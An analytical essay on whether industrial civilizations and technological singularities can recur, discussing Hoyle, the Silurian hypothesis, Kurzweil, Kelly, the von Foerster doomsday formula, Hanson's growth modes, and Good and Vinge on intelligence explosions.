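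Hoyle is right that coal and oil will not renew soon enough to help human survivors, but new coal could form in the time a successor species would take to evolve. Much of the coal in Britain and Pennsylvania is about 300 million years old, while the thick seams in Wyoming formed less than 65 million years ago, after the large dinosaurs had died out. If dinosaurs had built an industrial civilization and burned every seam they could find, we would still have had the coal in Wyoming. Geological processes also form new metal ores.

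The Earth may stay habitable for plants for another billion years or more, which leaves time for new coal to form. A species that evolved from today's apes within 10 million years would find little new coal, but one that appeared after 100 million years might find plenty. Hoyle meant his argument to apply to the whole planet, but it is therefore much stronger when applied only to our own descendants' fuel supply.

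The claim is also weak when applied to every planet. Coal comes from land plants that grew in swamps and did not decay, and other inhabited worlds may never have had any. The inhabitants of such a world could never industrialize if industry requires coal, but they might do so several times if charcoal or water power is enough.

### The Silurian hypothesis

If industry can arise more than once on a planet, it might have arisen on Earth before humans. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked in *The Silurian hypothesis* (2018) whether we would know if it had. They named the hypothesis after a race of intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.

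Buildings and tools would be poor evidence after so long. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and few areas of exposed ground are older than a couple of million years. The sea floor would also be poor evidence for very early periods, because nearly all of it is younger than about 180 million years. Very few living things become fossils, so a species that lasted only a few hundred thousand years could easily have left no fossils that anyone has found.

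Schmidt and Frank therefore considered what our own industry will leave in mud and rock. It will probably be a layer a few centimetres thick, with several unusual features:

- a change in the ratio of carbon isotopes, because fossil fuels contain less carbon-13 than the air does
- signs of rapid warming and of the extinction of many species
- extra nitrogen from fertilizer and extra metals from mining
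- plastics and other synthetic chemicals, if they last
- long-lived radioactive elements such as plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years, if there has been a large nuclear war

Several natural events left some of the same traces. About 56 million years ago, the world warmed by 5 to 7°C while a large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans. Schmidt and Frank compared this event and others with the present and found similarities, but most of the earlier changes seem to have been slower and to have plausible natural causes. Geologists may also be unable to tell whether a change that long ago took a few centuries or several thousand years. The synthetic chemicals and the plutonium would be the most convincing evidence, since nature produces few things like them.

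Schmidt and Frank conclude that the usual geological evidence would not clearly rule out an earlier civilization, though they strongly doubt that one existed. They also point out that the longest-lasting civilizations may be the hardest to detect. A society that used energy sparingly could survive for a long time but would leave a fainter geological layer than one that burned through its fuel in three centuries.

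Hoyle's argument suggests a further test for earlier industrial civilizations. If industrial societies use up the coal they can easily reach, untouched seams near the surface are evidence that nobody mined there after the seams formed. British and American miners found many such seams, some 300 million years old. This makes it less likely that an earlier coal-burning civilization has existed on those continents since then. It is not evidence against one that used other fuels or lived where erosion has since removed the rocks.

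### Adding reappearance to the Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we might detect:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the share that have planets, and nₑ is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three terms are the shares of these planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and detectable technology appears. L is the average number of years a civilization sends out signals.

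The Drake equation is usually read as allowing only one civilization on each planet that develops one. A proposed change multiplies the right-hand side by 1 + nᵣ, where nᵣ is the average number of times a new civilization appears on a planet after the first has ended. Schmidt and Frank similarly note that f_c could be greater than 1 if industrial civilizations arise repeatedly on the same planet. Hoyle's claim means that nᵣ is zero everywhere.

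The value of nᵣ depends partly on what ended the first civilization. If its star grew too hot, no other civilization can follow. If a war or an epidemic killed its members but spared other animals, a new species could evolve while the planet stays habitable. Suppose the planet stays habitable for another billion years, fuel and ores take 100 million years to renew, and another technological species has a 1 percent chance of arising in each 100-million-year period. Then nᵣ is about 0.1, and the estimate of N rises by a tenth. If the chance were 50 percent, nᵣ would be 5, and N would be six times as large as if no civilization followed the first.

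A recovery by the same species fits better into L. If people lost radio for 2,000 years and then rebuilt it, the Earth would send out signals during two separate periods, and their combined length would be the Earth's contribution to the average. Counting the second period in nᵣ as well would count it twice.

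## Whether growth curves point to a singular moment

Hoyle expected industry to arise only once because it uses up resources. Ray Kurzweil predicts a unique event because of how fast technology improves. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that each advance gives people better tools for making the next one, so progress accelerates. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his estimate, the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every ten years. He therefore estimates that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. The second figure is roughly the sum of ten decades, each with twice the progress of the last: 20 + 40 + 80 + ... + 10,240.

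Kurzweil uses two main kinds of evidence. The first is that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2000. The second is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how long ago each major development happened against the time until the next. Two billion years separate the first life from complex cells, but only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. When both scales are logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten, the points lie close to a straight line.

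Kurzweil expects machines to match people at everything by 2029 and dates the singularity to 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He works out his dates by comparing computers with brains. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, he assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He calculates that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing in about 2023 and the capacity of all human brains together in about 2049. He also mentions a stricter estimate for the brain, a thousand times higher, which would delay the 2023 date by about ten years at one doubling a year.

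Kelly answered in 2006 with *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, and republished it in his newsletter in 2026. He accepts that technology is accelerating but doubts that people are clever enough to start a runaway improvement in intelligence. He points out that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. People might be able to copy a human mind but not improve on it. But his main argument is about the charts and does not depend on how clever people are.

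### Why an exponential curve has no special date

If a quantity doubles every ten years, a chart of its last hundred years, with today's level at the top, looks almost flat for most of its length and then shoots up at the right-hand edge. The curve is at half the chart's height ten years before the end, a quarter twenty years before, and about a thousandth a century before. If the doubling had been going on for long enough, someone in 1800 would have drawn the same curve for the previous hundred years, and would have thought that the great change was about to happen.

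The reason is simple. If x(t) is the level in year t, then s years later

x(t + s) = 2^(s/10) × x(t)

The curve grows by about 7 percent a year at every point. Moving along it multiplies every height by the same number, so the curve looks the same once the vertical axis is rescaled. Kurzweil writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where growth becomes explosive, but where the knee appears depends on the chart's vertical scale. Kelly illustrates this with drawings by Philip Winston. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical looks nearly flat, and a new part that looks vertical appears at the end.

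An exponential curve can still help predict a date if something other than the curve makes a particular level important. A pan of water on a stove warms smoothly, but at 100°C it boils. Kurzweil makes this kind of prediction when he compares computers with the brain, so Kelly's argument about charts does not refute it. But Kurzweil needs a separate reason to think that something dramatic will happen when computers reach the brain's capacity, because the curve can show only when they will reach it.

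### Growth that does reach infinity

Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last: 40 years, then 20, 10, 5 and so on. These times add up to 80 years, because each doubling takes half of the time remaining. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 80 years, so the mathematical curve reaches infinity at a specific date, called a finite-time singularity.

This date is the same whenever the forecast is made, unlike the steep part of an exponential curve. A forecaster at the start would expect it in 80 years, one 40 years after the start would expect it in 40, and one 60 years after the start would expect it in 20.

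The simplest equation that produces this pattern is dx/dt = ax², where a is a constant. It makes x grow faster than in proportion to its size. In exponential growth, doubling x doubles the amount added each year, but here it quadruples that amount. The date follows in a few steps:

1. Divide both sides by x² to get (1/x²) dx/dt = a.
2. The left-hand side is the rate at which 1/x falls, so 1/x falls by a every year.
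3. If x starts at x₀, then after t years 1/x = 1/x₀ − at.
4. This reaches zero, and x reaches infinity, at t* = 1/(ax₀).
5. Before then, x = 1/(a(t* − t)), so x is inversely proportional to the time left.
6. For x to double, the time left must halve. Each doubling therefore takes half of the time that remains.

With x₀ = 1 and a = 1/80, t* is 80 years and the first doubling takes 40 years, as in the example. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic because the graph of a constant divided by a quantity that shrinks steadily to zero is a hyperbola.

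Doublings can keep getting shorter without growth ever reaching a singular moment. If they take 40 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. The table compares the three patterns.

| Length of successive doublings, in years | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings | Time for 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40 … | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |
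| 40, 20, 13.3, 10 … | 117 years | 207 years | 299 years |
| 40, 20, 10, 5 … | just under 80 years | just under 80 years | just under 80 years |

Kurzweil believes that computing follows something close to the middle row, which he calls double exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His appendix includes the equation dW/dt = W² for the world's knowledge, W, and notes that it leads to a singularity. He rejects this equation because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data better. The percentage growth rate of a double exponential does rise over time, so Kelly is wrong to treat it like steady doubling. But it never reaches infinity, so, like steady doubling, it doesn't single out a date.

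A small change in a model's assumptions can determine whether it predicts a date for the singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially. If computers do the work at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the equation derived above and becomes infinite in finite time. But if speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential even when computers do all the work. If speed grows with the square of knowledge, the model again predicts a singularity. Moravec thought his original assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect.

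Kelly's objection therefore refutes attempts to read a date from the shape of an exponential curve, but not hyperbolic forecasts, which have to be tested against what happens.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual view that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food and attract predators. They thought humans might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and grow faster per head. They assumed that the growth rate rises with the population N as a₀N^(1/k), which gives

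dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

When k = 1, this is the same equation as before. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the year. The value of k was thus almost exactly 1, and the typical error was about 7 percent.

The formula gives an infinite population at t = 2026.87, or about 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day, which was von Foerster's birthday, was partly a joke. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". According to the paper, our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death".

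To show how steady the date was, von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. An exponential curve gives no such date, because it never reaches infinity. Several news reports in 2026, including UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), nevertheless described the forecast as exponential. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year from 1960 would have produced about 11 billion people by 2026, a large but finite number.

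The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, cited by UA.News, says the population began to fall below the prediction in about 1993. The two dates roughly agree, given the uncertainty in the estimates. MacEachern adds that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts.

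The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at a little over 2 percent a year in the early 1960s, soon after the paper came out. The formula required the rate to keep rising, but by the mid-1970s it had fallen below the required level. The total population was still above the formula's projection then, so it took almost another twenty years to fall below it.

Population growth stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that better medicine, sanitation and food had sped up growth by keeping more children alive, rather than by raising birth rates. Once fewer children died, parents chose smaller families, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the same change as a break in a loop in which more people produced more inventions, which in turn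 supported more people. The loop broke when wealth stopped leading to larger families. He speculates that artificial intelligence could restore it by letting people turn money into researchers.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that the birth rate needed to fall by about half, to just over two children per family, and that arranging this would be extraordinarily difficult. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Most of the decline came from families deciding separately, although some governments, notably China's, used compulsion. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

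No real population can become infinite, so growth that has followed a curve with a finite-time singularity must leave it before the fitted date. That date is therefore best read as a deadline for the pattern to end, and the curve does not show how or how much earlier it will end. For population, the pattern ended about thirty years before the fitted date judging by the total, and about fifty years before it judging by the growth rate. Popper would have called the pattern a trend that lasted only as long as the conditions that produced it.

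A long, close fit to a hyperbola is weak evidence that growth will keep following it. Suppose that the quantity in the 80-year example has a ceiling at 100 times its starting level, and that growth slows in proportion as it nears the ceiling. The pure hyperbola reaches 20 times the starting level after 76 years, and the curve with a ceiling reaches it after about 79. A forecaster with rough data might see almost no difference until then, even though the second curve will soon level off while the first heads for infinity. The population formula also fails when extended far enough into the past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

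### Milestones that pile up at the present

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" also implies a hyperbola, although he rejects infinite growth. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev re-analysed this series of milestones. Korotayev (2020), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives the best-fitting curve as

y = 2.054 / x^1.003

where y is the number of major transitions per year and x is the number of years left before the singularity. The best fit puts the singularity in 2029. At x = 1,000 years, the formula gives roughly one transition every 500 years, and at x = 100, roughly one every 50.

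Kelly discusses the same chart but misreads its shape. He says that exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales, but it does so only when the growing quantity is on a logarithmic scale and time is on a linear one. When both scales are logarithmic, as in the countdown chart, a straight line at this slope indicates a hyperbola.

He is on firmer ground about where the chart ends. Kurzweil measures time backwards from the present, so if the line continues, the gaps between milestones must shrink to nothing today. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line past the point where Kurzweil had stopped it, about thirty years before, and it suggested that the singularity was already happening. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but any of his contemporaries would do.)

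Whether Kelly is right about 1800 depends on how people choose milestones. If transitions follow Korotayev's curve, the curve's end was still 229 years away in 1800, and transitions were arriving about once a century. On a chart drawn then, the gaps between the most recent transitions would have stopped shrinking, and the line would have bent. It would have stayed straight only if people in 1800 had included recent events that seemed important to them but that we no longer list.

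In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at the start of European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap is half the last, the gaps add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540. Schmidhuber had found a similar pattern in his own list of milestones, which converges in about 2040. In a later essay, *2006* (2007), he suggests that the pattern may arise because people give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past.

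People's habit of remembering fewer events from the more distant past would by itself produce the chart. Suppose people remember one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, and they lie on a straight line that ends at the present. People would get the same line in any century, even if important events had always happened at a constant rate.

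The physicist Theodore Modis combined several lists of great events into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil used as evidence for a coming singularity. Modis later criticized that argument. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeats a 2012 passage suggesting that the apparent acceleration may be "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the internet. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will know what either was.

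Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he chose convenient events. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. This shows that the trend does not depend on Kurzweil's taste. But all the compilers lived at about the same time, so they may share a bias towards events that were recent for them. A better test would use lists made in 1700 or 1800.

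The close fit is also weaker evidence than it appears. Korotayev's curve has an R² of 0.9989, so it accounts for almost all of the variation in the data. But the gap after an event can never be longer than the time from that event to the present, so only old events can be followed by very long gaps. Suppose each event on a list comes at random somewhere between a tenth and nine-tenths of the way from the previous event to the present. About 25 such events would cover the span from ten billion years ago to ten years ago, and a straight line would typically fit them with an R² of about 0.99.

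Other lists give other dates. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", while the Modis–Kurzweil list has 27 milestones, according to P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time*. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017) gives 2004, a date already past, as the singularity for a series associated with Panov and the historian Igor Diakonov. A researcher interviewed in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?* takes such dates to mean the end of acceleration, not infinite progress. He thinks a singularity can happen more than once. He places one in 2018, expects growth to speed up again from 2030, and places another in 2106, give or take twenty or thirty years.

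Some of the acceleration is certainly real. Population grew faster and faster until the 1960s, and that measurement doesn't depend on which events people remember as important. The milestone charts add little evidence because they mix real change with people's weaker memory of the distant past, and they don't show how much each contributes.

### Seeing a transition from the inside

Kelly's most important point, in his view, is that people cannot perceive a great transition while they are in it. He writes that a mind may look like a sudden leap compared with a single neuron, but from the neuron's position there is only a slow gathering of more neurons. He thinks language arrived the same way. In a story he borrows from a friend, one caveman tells the others around a fire that they are talking, and they ask whether he has been drinking. The technology writer Esther Dyson suggested to him that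 waking up is similar, since a dreamer does not know that waking is possible.

Danto's narrative sentences support part of this, since they depend on later events. In *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*, Snarkmarket's 2009 discussion of the essay, a contributor said more plainly that the changes are real but too big and too gradual for busy people to see from inside.

Kelly goes further when he calls transitions "completely imperceptible" to the people in them. Neurons perceive nothing, so comparing people to them tells us little about what people would notice. Whether people notice a change also depends on its speed. Language probably developed over so many generations that no one could compare life before and after it. But everyone over forty in 2005 could remember adult life without the Web. The physicists who watched the first atomic bomb explode in 1945 knew immediately that something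 important had changed, although they could not know what would follow.

The claim is also hard to test. If a transition feels like ordinary life to everyone in it, then ordinary life is not evidence against one. Kelly accepts this. He expects a real shift to a new level of organization within the next hundred years and thinks life will seem normal throughout it, but he rejects the idea that a growth curve can date the shift.

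### Whether Kelly's two essays agree

In 2005 Kelly treated the Machine's birth as a discontinuity, but a year later he wrote that the singularity is "a continuum" and not a discrete event. The 2006 essay opens with the feeling that computers and the Web are bringing about "a singularity-like event", and offers a better explanation of that same transformation. This weakens the possible defense that the first essay was about a network and the second about superhuman intelligence.

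*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) separates three ideas that writers often combine under the word "singularity": acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superhuman intelligence. In his 2006 essay, Kelly argues that acceleration does not imply a discontinuity. The 2005 essay asserts a discontinuity but bases it mainly on people and computers joining into one system, not on the shape of a curve, so both claims can be true.

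Even if Kelly is right that transitions are continuous, this does not settle whether they can be repeated. The Machine could have come together over twenty years, with no exact moment of birth, and still have done so only once. A sharp transition can also happen many times, as when water freezes at a definite temperature.

The essays conflict more seriously over what people can know. In 2005 Kelly told his readers that they were alive when the Machine was born. In 2006 he argued that nobody can perceive such a transition from inside, and that people at any date can draw a chart showing the decisive moment as now. His 2005 announcement is an example of what he later warned against. Even if he had inferred the birth without perceiving it, he would need evidence that his readers' time was special, and the 2005 essay offers mostly impressive numbers about a system that was doubling every few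 years.

An objection from a reader, addressed as Michael, to the 2026 republication brought the two essays' positions closer together. Michael argued that a phase transition is a sudden change in how things are organized and can happen while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The giant component in the random-graph model appears this way as links accumulate. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed that he had confused this sort of change with runaway growth in intelligence, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now".

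If Kelly accepts this distinction, he can keep the idea that the Machine has a birth, but he has to give up the 2006 essay's statement that there are no discrete points to find. He would also have to look for the birth in how the parts of the network connect, because a chart of its growth cannot show it.

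## Whether a technological singularity would be one of a series or the last

The shape of a growth curve cannot show when a singularity will happen, but earlier transitions may still help people judge whether one is coming and what would follow. Some writers count the transitions to farming and industry as earlier singularities and expect another of the same sort. Others argue that machines more intelligent than people would differ in kind from any earlier technology, so their arrival would have no precedent and might have no successor. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* lists the singularity's uniqueness among the basic questions on which published accounts disagree.

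### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), divides the human past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate before shifting to a much faster one. Hanson measured growth by world product, the value of everything that people produce in a year. Nobody recorded this for most of the past, so he used estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population. Until recent centuries most people lived near subsistence, so population is a fair guide to how much they produced.

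Hanson then looked for a few exponential curves that together would match 54 estimates covering two million years. His preferred version has three curves, for hunting, farming and industry. For comparison, he added an earlier mode in which the largest animal brains grew.

| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | – |
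| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4900 BC | 7.6 | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | 140 times |

The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, not every 6.3. He explained the difference by supposing that the world was still partway from farming to industry. If x is the size of the old economy and y the size of the new one, their combined size in his model is

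(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two economies add up. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so the change is abrupt. When a is close to zero, each economy makes the other more productive and the change is slow. The best fit for the start of farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. For industry it is 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

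To project the next shift, Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones in two respects:

1. Growth speeds up by one of the factors seen before. Dividing 6.3 years by each factor gives a new doubling time of between about 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.
2. The present mode lasts for as many doublings of world product as an earlier one did. The farming and hunting figures give 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. The sixteen doublings of brain size give 2072.

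In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson proposed that machines able to do most mental work could cause the next singularity. Most innovations improve one small part of the economy, so even a spectacular one barely changes the whole. Replacing human labour would have a much larger effect, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories could also produce machine workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, and computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows. Hanson thought these machines were most likely to be computer copies of scanned human brains. They would need to be only about as capable as people, not superhumanly intelligent, to cause the singularity he described.

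In the essay, Hanson predicts that the economy would then double every week to every month, after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. But if the economy starts out doubling every 15 years, that speed-up would make it double every three weeks to three months. The prediction fits the 6.3-year doubling time from the earlier paper better. Hanson also wrote that the next singularity would be at least the third, or the fifth counting the growth of brains and, before that, of the universe.

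### How well the series holds up

Hanson tested his approach by fitting models to data that stopped in 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth. But industry was well under way by 1900, so he was projecting a mode that had already begun, which is easier than foreseeing a new one.

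Someone in 1600 using Hanson's method and his figures for the earlier modes would have predicted the next shift for about AD 3200, some fifteen centuries too late. This assumes that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, or 8.9 doublings of 909 years each. The forecast of the new growth rate would have been much better, since the earlier speedup factors give a doubling time of about 4 to 6 years and industry reached about 15. Hanson likewise found that his estimates of dates were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

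His preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. In the model, the old and new economies reach the same size in 2020, and total output at that point grows at the average of their two rates. Output should then double about every 12.5 years, growing by nearly 6 percent a year. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent in a typical year.

The close agreement among the speed-ups depends on Hanson's choice of model. The sum of four exponentials adds a mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The speed-ups are then about 150, 270, 15 and 4, and the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Both models have the same number of adjustable parameters, and the preferred one has a total squared error only 8.5 percent smaller. The data therefore hardly distinguish a history of similar jumps from one of shrinking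 jumps.

The figures for early humans are especially weak. Hanson had only two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He placed the second in the middle of its range, at 750,000 BC. If there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the population doubled every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and every 250,000 years after it, which looks steady. If the second estimate is instead dated to 1 million BC, the doubling times become 180,000 and 330,000 years, so growth slowed. If it is dated to 500,000 BC, they become 270,000 and 160,000 years, so growth sped up.

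Hanson also chose the modes in hindsight. The archaeologist Gordon Childe counted the rise of cities as a separate revolution, which would make a different series. The size of animal brains is not an economic quantity, and without it only two speed-ups remain.

Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than through separate transitions, in which case there is no series of past singularities for another to extend. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, observes that modern growth could reflect either a new mode or continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend, though it describes the analysis as very crude.

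The evidence for continuous acceleration is also weak. Ben Garfinkel examined several sets of archaeological data and was confident only that growth had sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A reader replying to Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* complained that almost everyone in this field, including Hanson, fails to systematically measure how well a model fits the data.

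Hanson's forecasts changed considerably. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (April 1998), he used a different model and put the shift to fast growth about 150 years away. Two months later, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that it might come within about 50 years. In the 2000 revision of his paper, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

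### Singularities that may already have happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found in that period all the features that people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew so fast that even geniuses could not make long-term forecasts. People's work, surroundings and ways of thinking changed completely, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. People also became parts of huge, expanding information-processing systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, which he considers inhuman but not intelligent in the way people are.

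DeLong, whose estimates Hanson had used, took up Shalizi's idea but divided the change differently. In his account, the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns of modern life. In Shalizi's account, the singularity ended almost a century before 2010.

A writer in The New Atlantis objected that a singularity whose occurrence is open to debate cannot be the one its believers hope for. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sudden and obvious transformation, but it works less well against Vinge. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours, from a soft one that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. He was far more hopeful about the soft kind.

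Shalizi's example, the nineteenth century, did not involve superhuman intelligence. Vinge called such intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. The nineteenth century therefore counts as a singularity only if the definition requires a great upheaval but not superhuman intelligence. Shalizi's argument is also poor evidence that singularities come in a series. He names only one, in the past, which is consistent with singularities happening only once.

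The physicist Eric Chaisson places superhuman intelligence in a series. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, he ranks galaxies, living things, societies and machines by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second, which has risen as more complex systems have appeared. Chaisson expects something beyond human intelligence to come next but sees no reason to think this step will be more important than earlier ones. However, a step that is minor in the history of the universe could still be the most important one for people. For example, the origin of land plants was a small event by the same standard, but humans would not exist without it.

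In their 2011 paper *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?*, Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas raise the possibility of more than one singularity. Grinin, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, lists the paper among the replies to Kurzweil. "Singularity" could mean cheap machine labour, machines that outthink people or a merger of people with machines. These could arrive decades apart, so a date for one would not be a date for the others.

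### Good's last invention

The main argument that the next transition would differ in kind comes from Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. With all earlier tools, from the plough to the computer, people still had to do the inventing, whereas Good's machine would design its own successors. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In Good's argument, the first such machine would be the last invention that people *needed* to make, but they could go on inventing, as people still play chess against each other although computers play better. The machines would also go on inventing, possibly very quickly, so the argument allows for any number of later transitions that machines bring about.

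Vinge doubted that people would keep the machine under control, which was Good's condition. He thought it would not be a tool for humans, any more than humans are tools for rabbits. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it.

The explosion requires a further assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Vinge imagined a similar disappointment, in which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of computer speed. Each doubling of speed then adds the same fixed amount, so exponential improvement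 in hardware produces only linear improvement in software.

Economists have studied the same loop for the whole economy. Machines produce output, people use some of the output to build more machines, and the shortage of human workers normally limits the process. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains that standard models usually predict explosive growth if machines can replace those workers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such forecasts rest on a knife-edge. To see why, let K be the stock of machines, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

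dK/dt = 0.1Kᵅ

The exponent α measures the returns to adding machines. In every case K at first grows by about 10 percent a year, but the later results differ greatly.

| Returns, α | K after 10 years | K after 50 years | K after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,100 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

With α at 1.1, K reaches infinity after 100 years. With α at 0.9, its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. But after ten years, the highest value of K is only about a tenth larger than the lowest, and ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference.

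The same difficulty affects any evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research. If a laboratory's machines do more of its research each year, Good's loop has started, at least in part, but a few years of results would not show whether the returns will fall, hold steady or rise. Faster research could also be the start of a new growth mode in Hanson's sense, so it would support both views about equally and would not show whether another transition could follow.

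### Vinge's limit on foresight

Vinge's claim is about what people can know beforehand. He described the singularity as a point at which people must discard their existing models. He thought science fiction writers had met this problem first because they try to imagine in detail what technology will do. They could once set their most distant fantasies millions of years ahead, but by the 1980s they felt "an opaque wall" only a little way into the future, because a plausible story had to include minds they could not imagine.

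Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are like human minds but faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some way that speed cannot supply. The limit on foresight is much stronger for strongly superhuman minds. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, people cannot work out what a strongly superhuman mind would do merely by thinking for longer.

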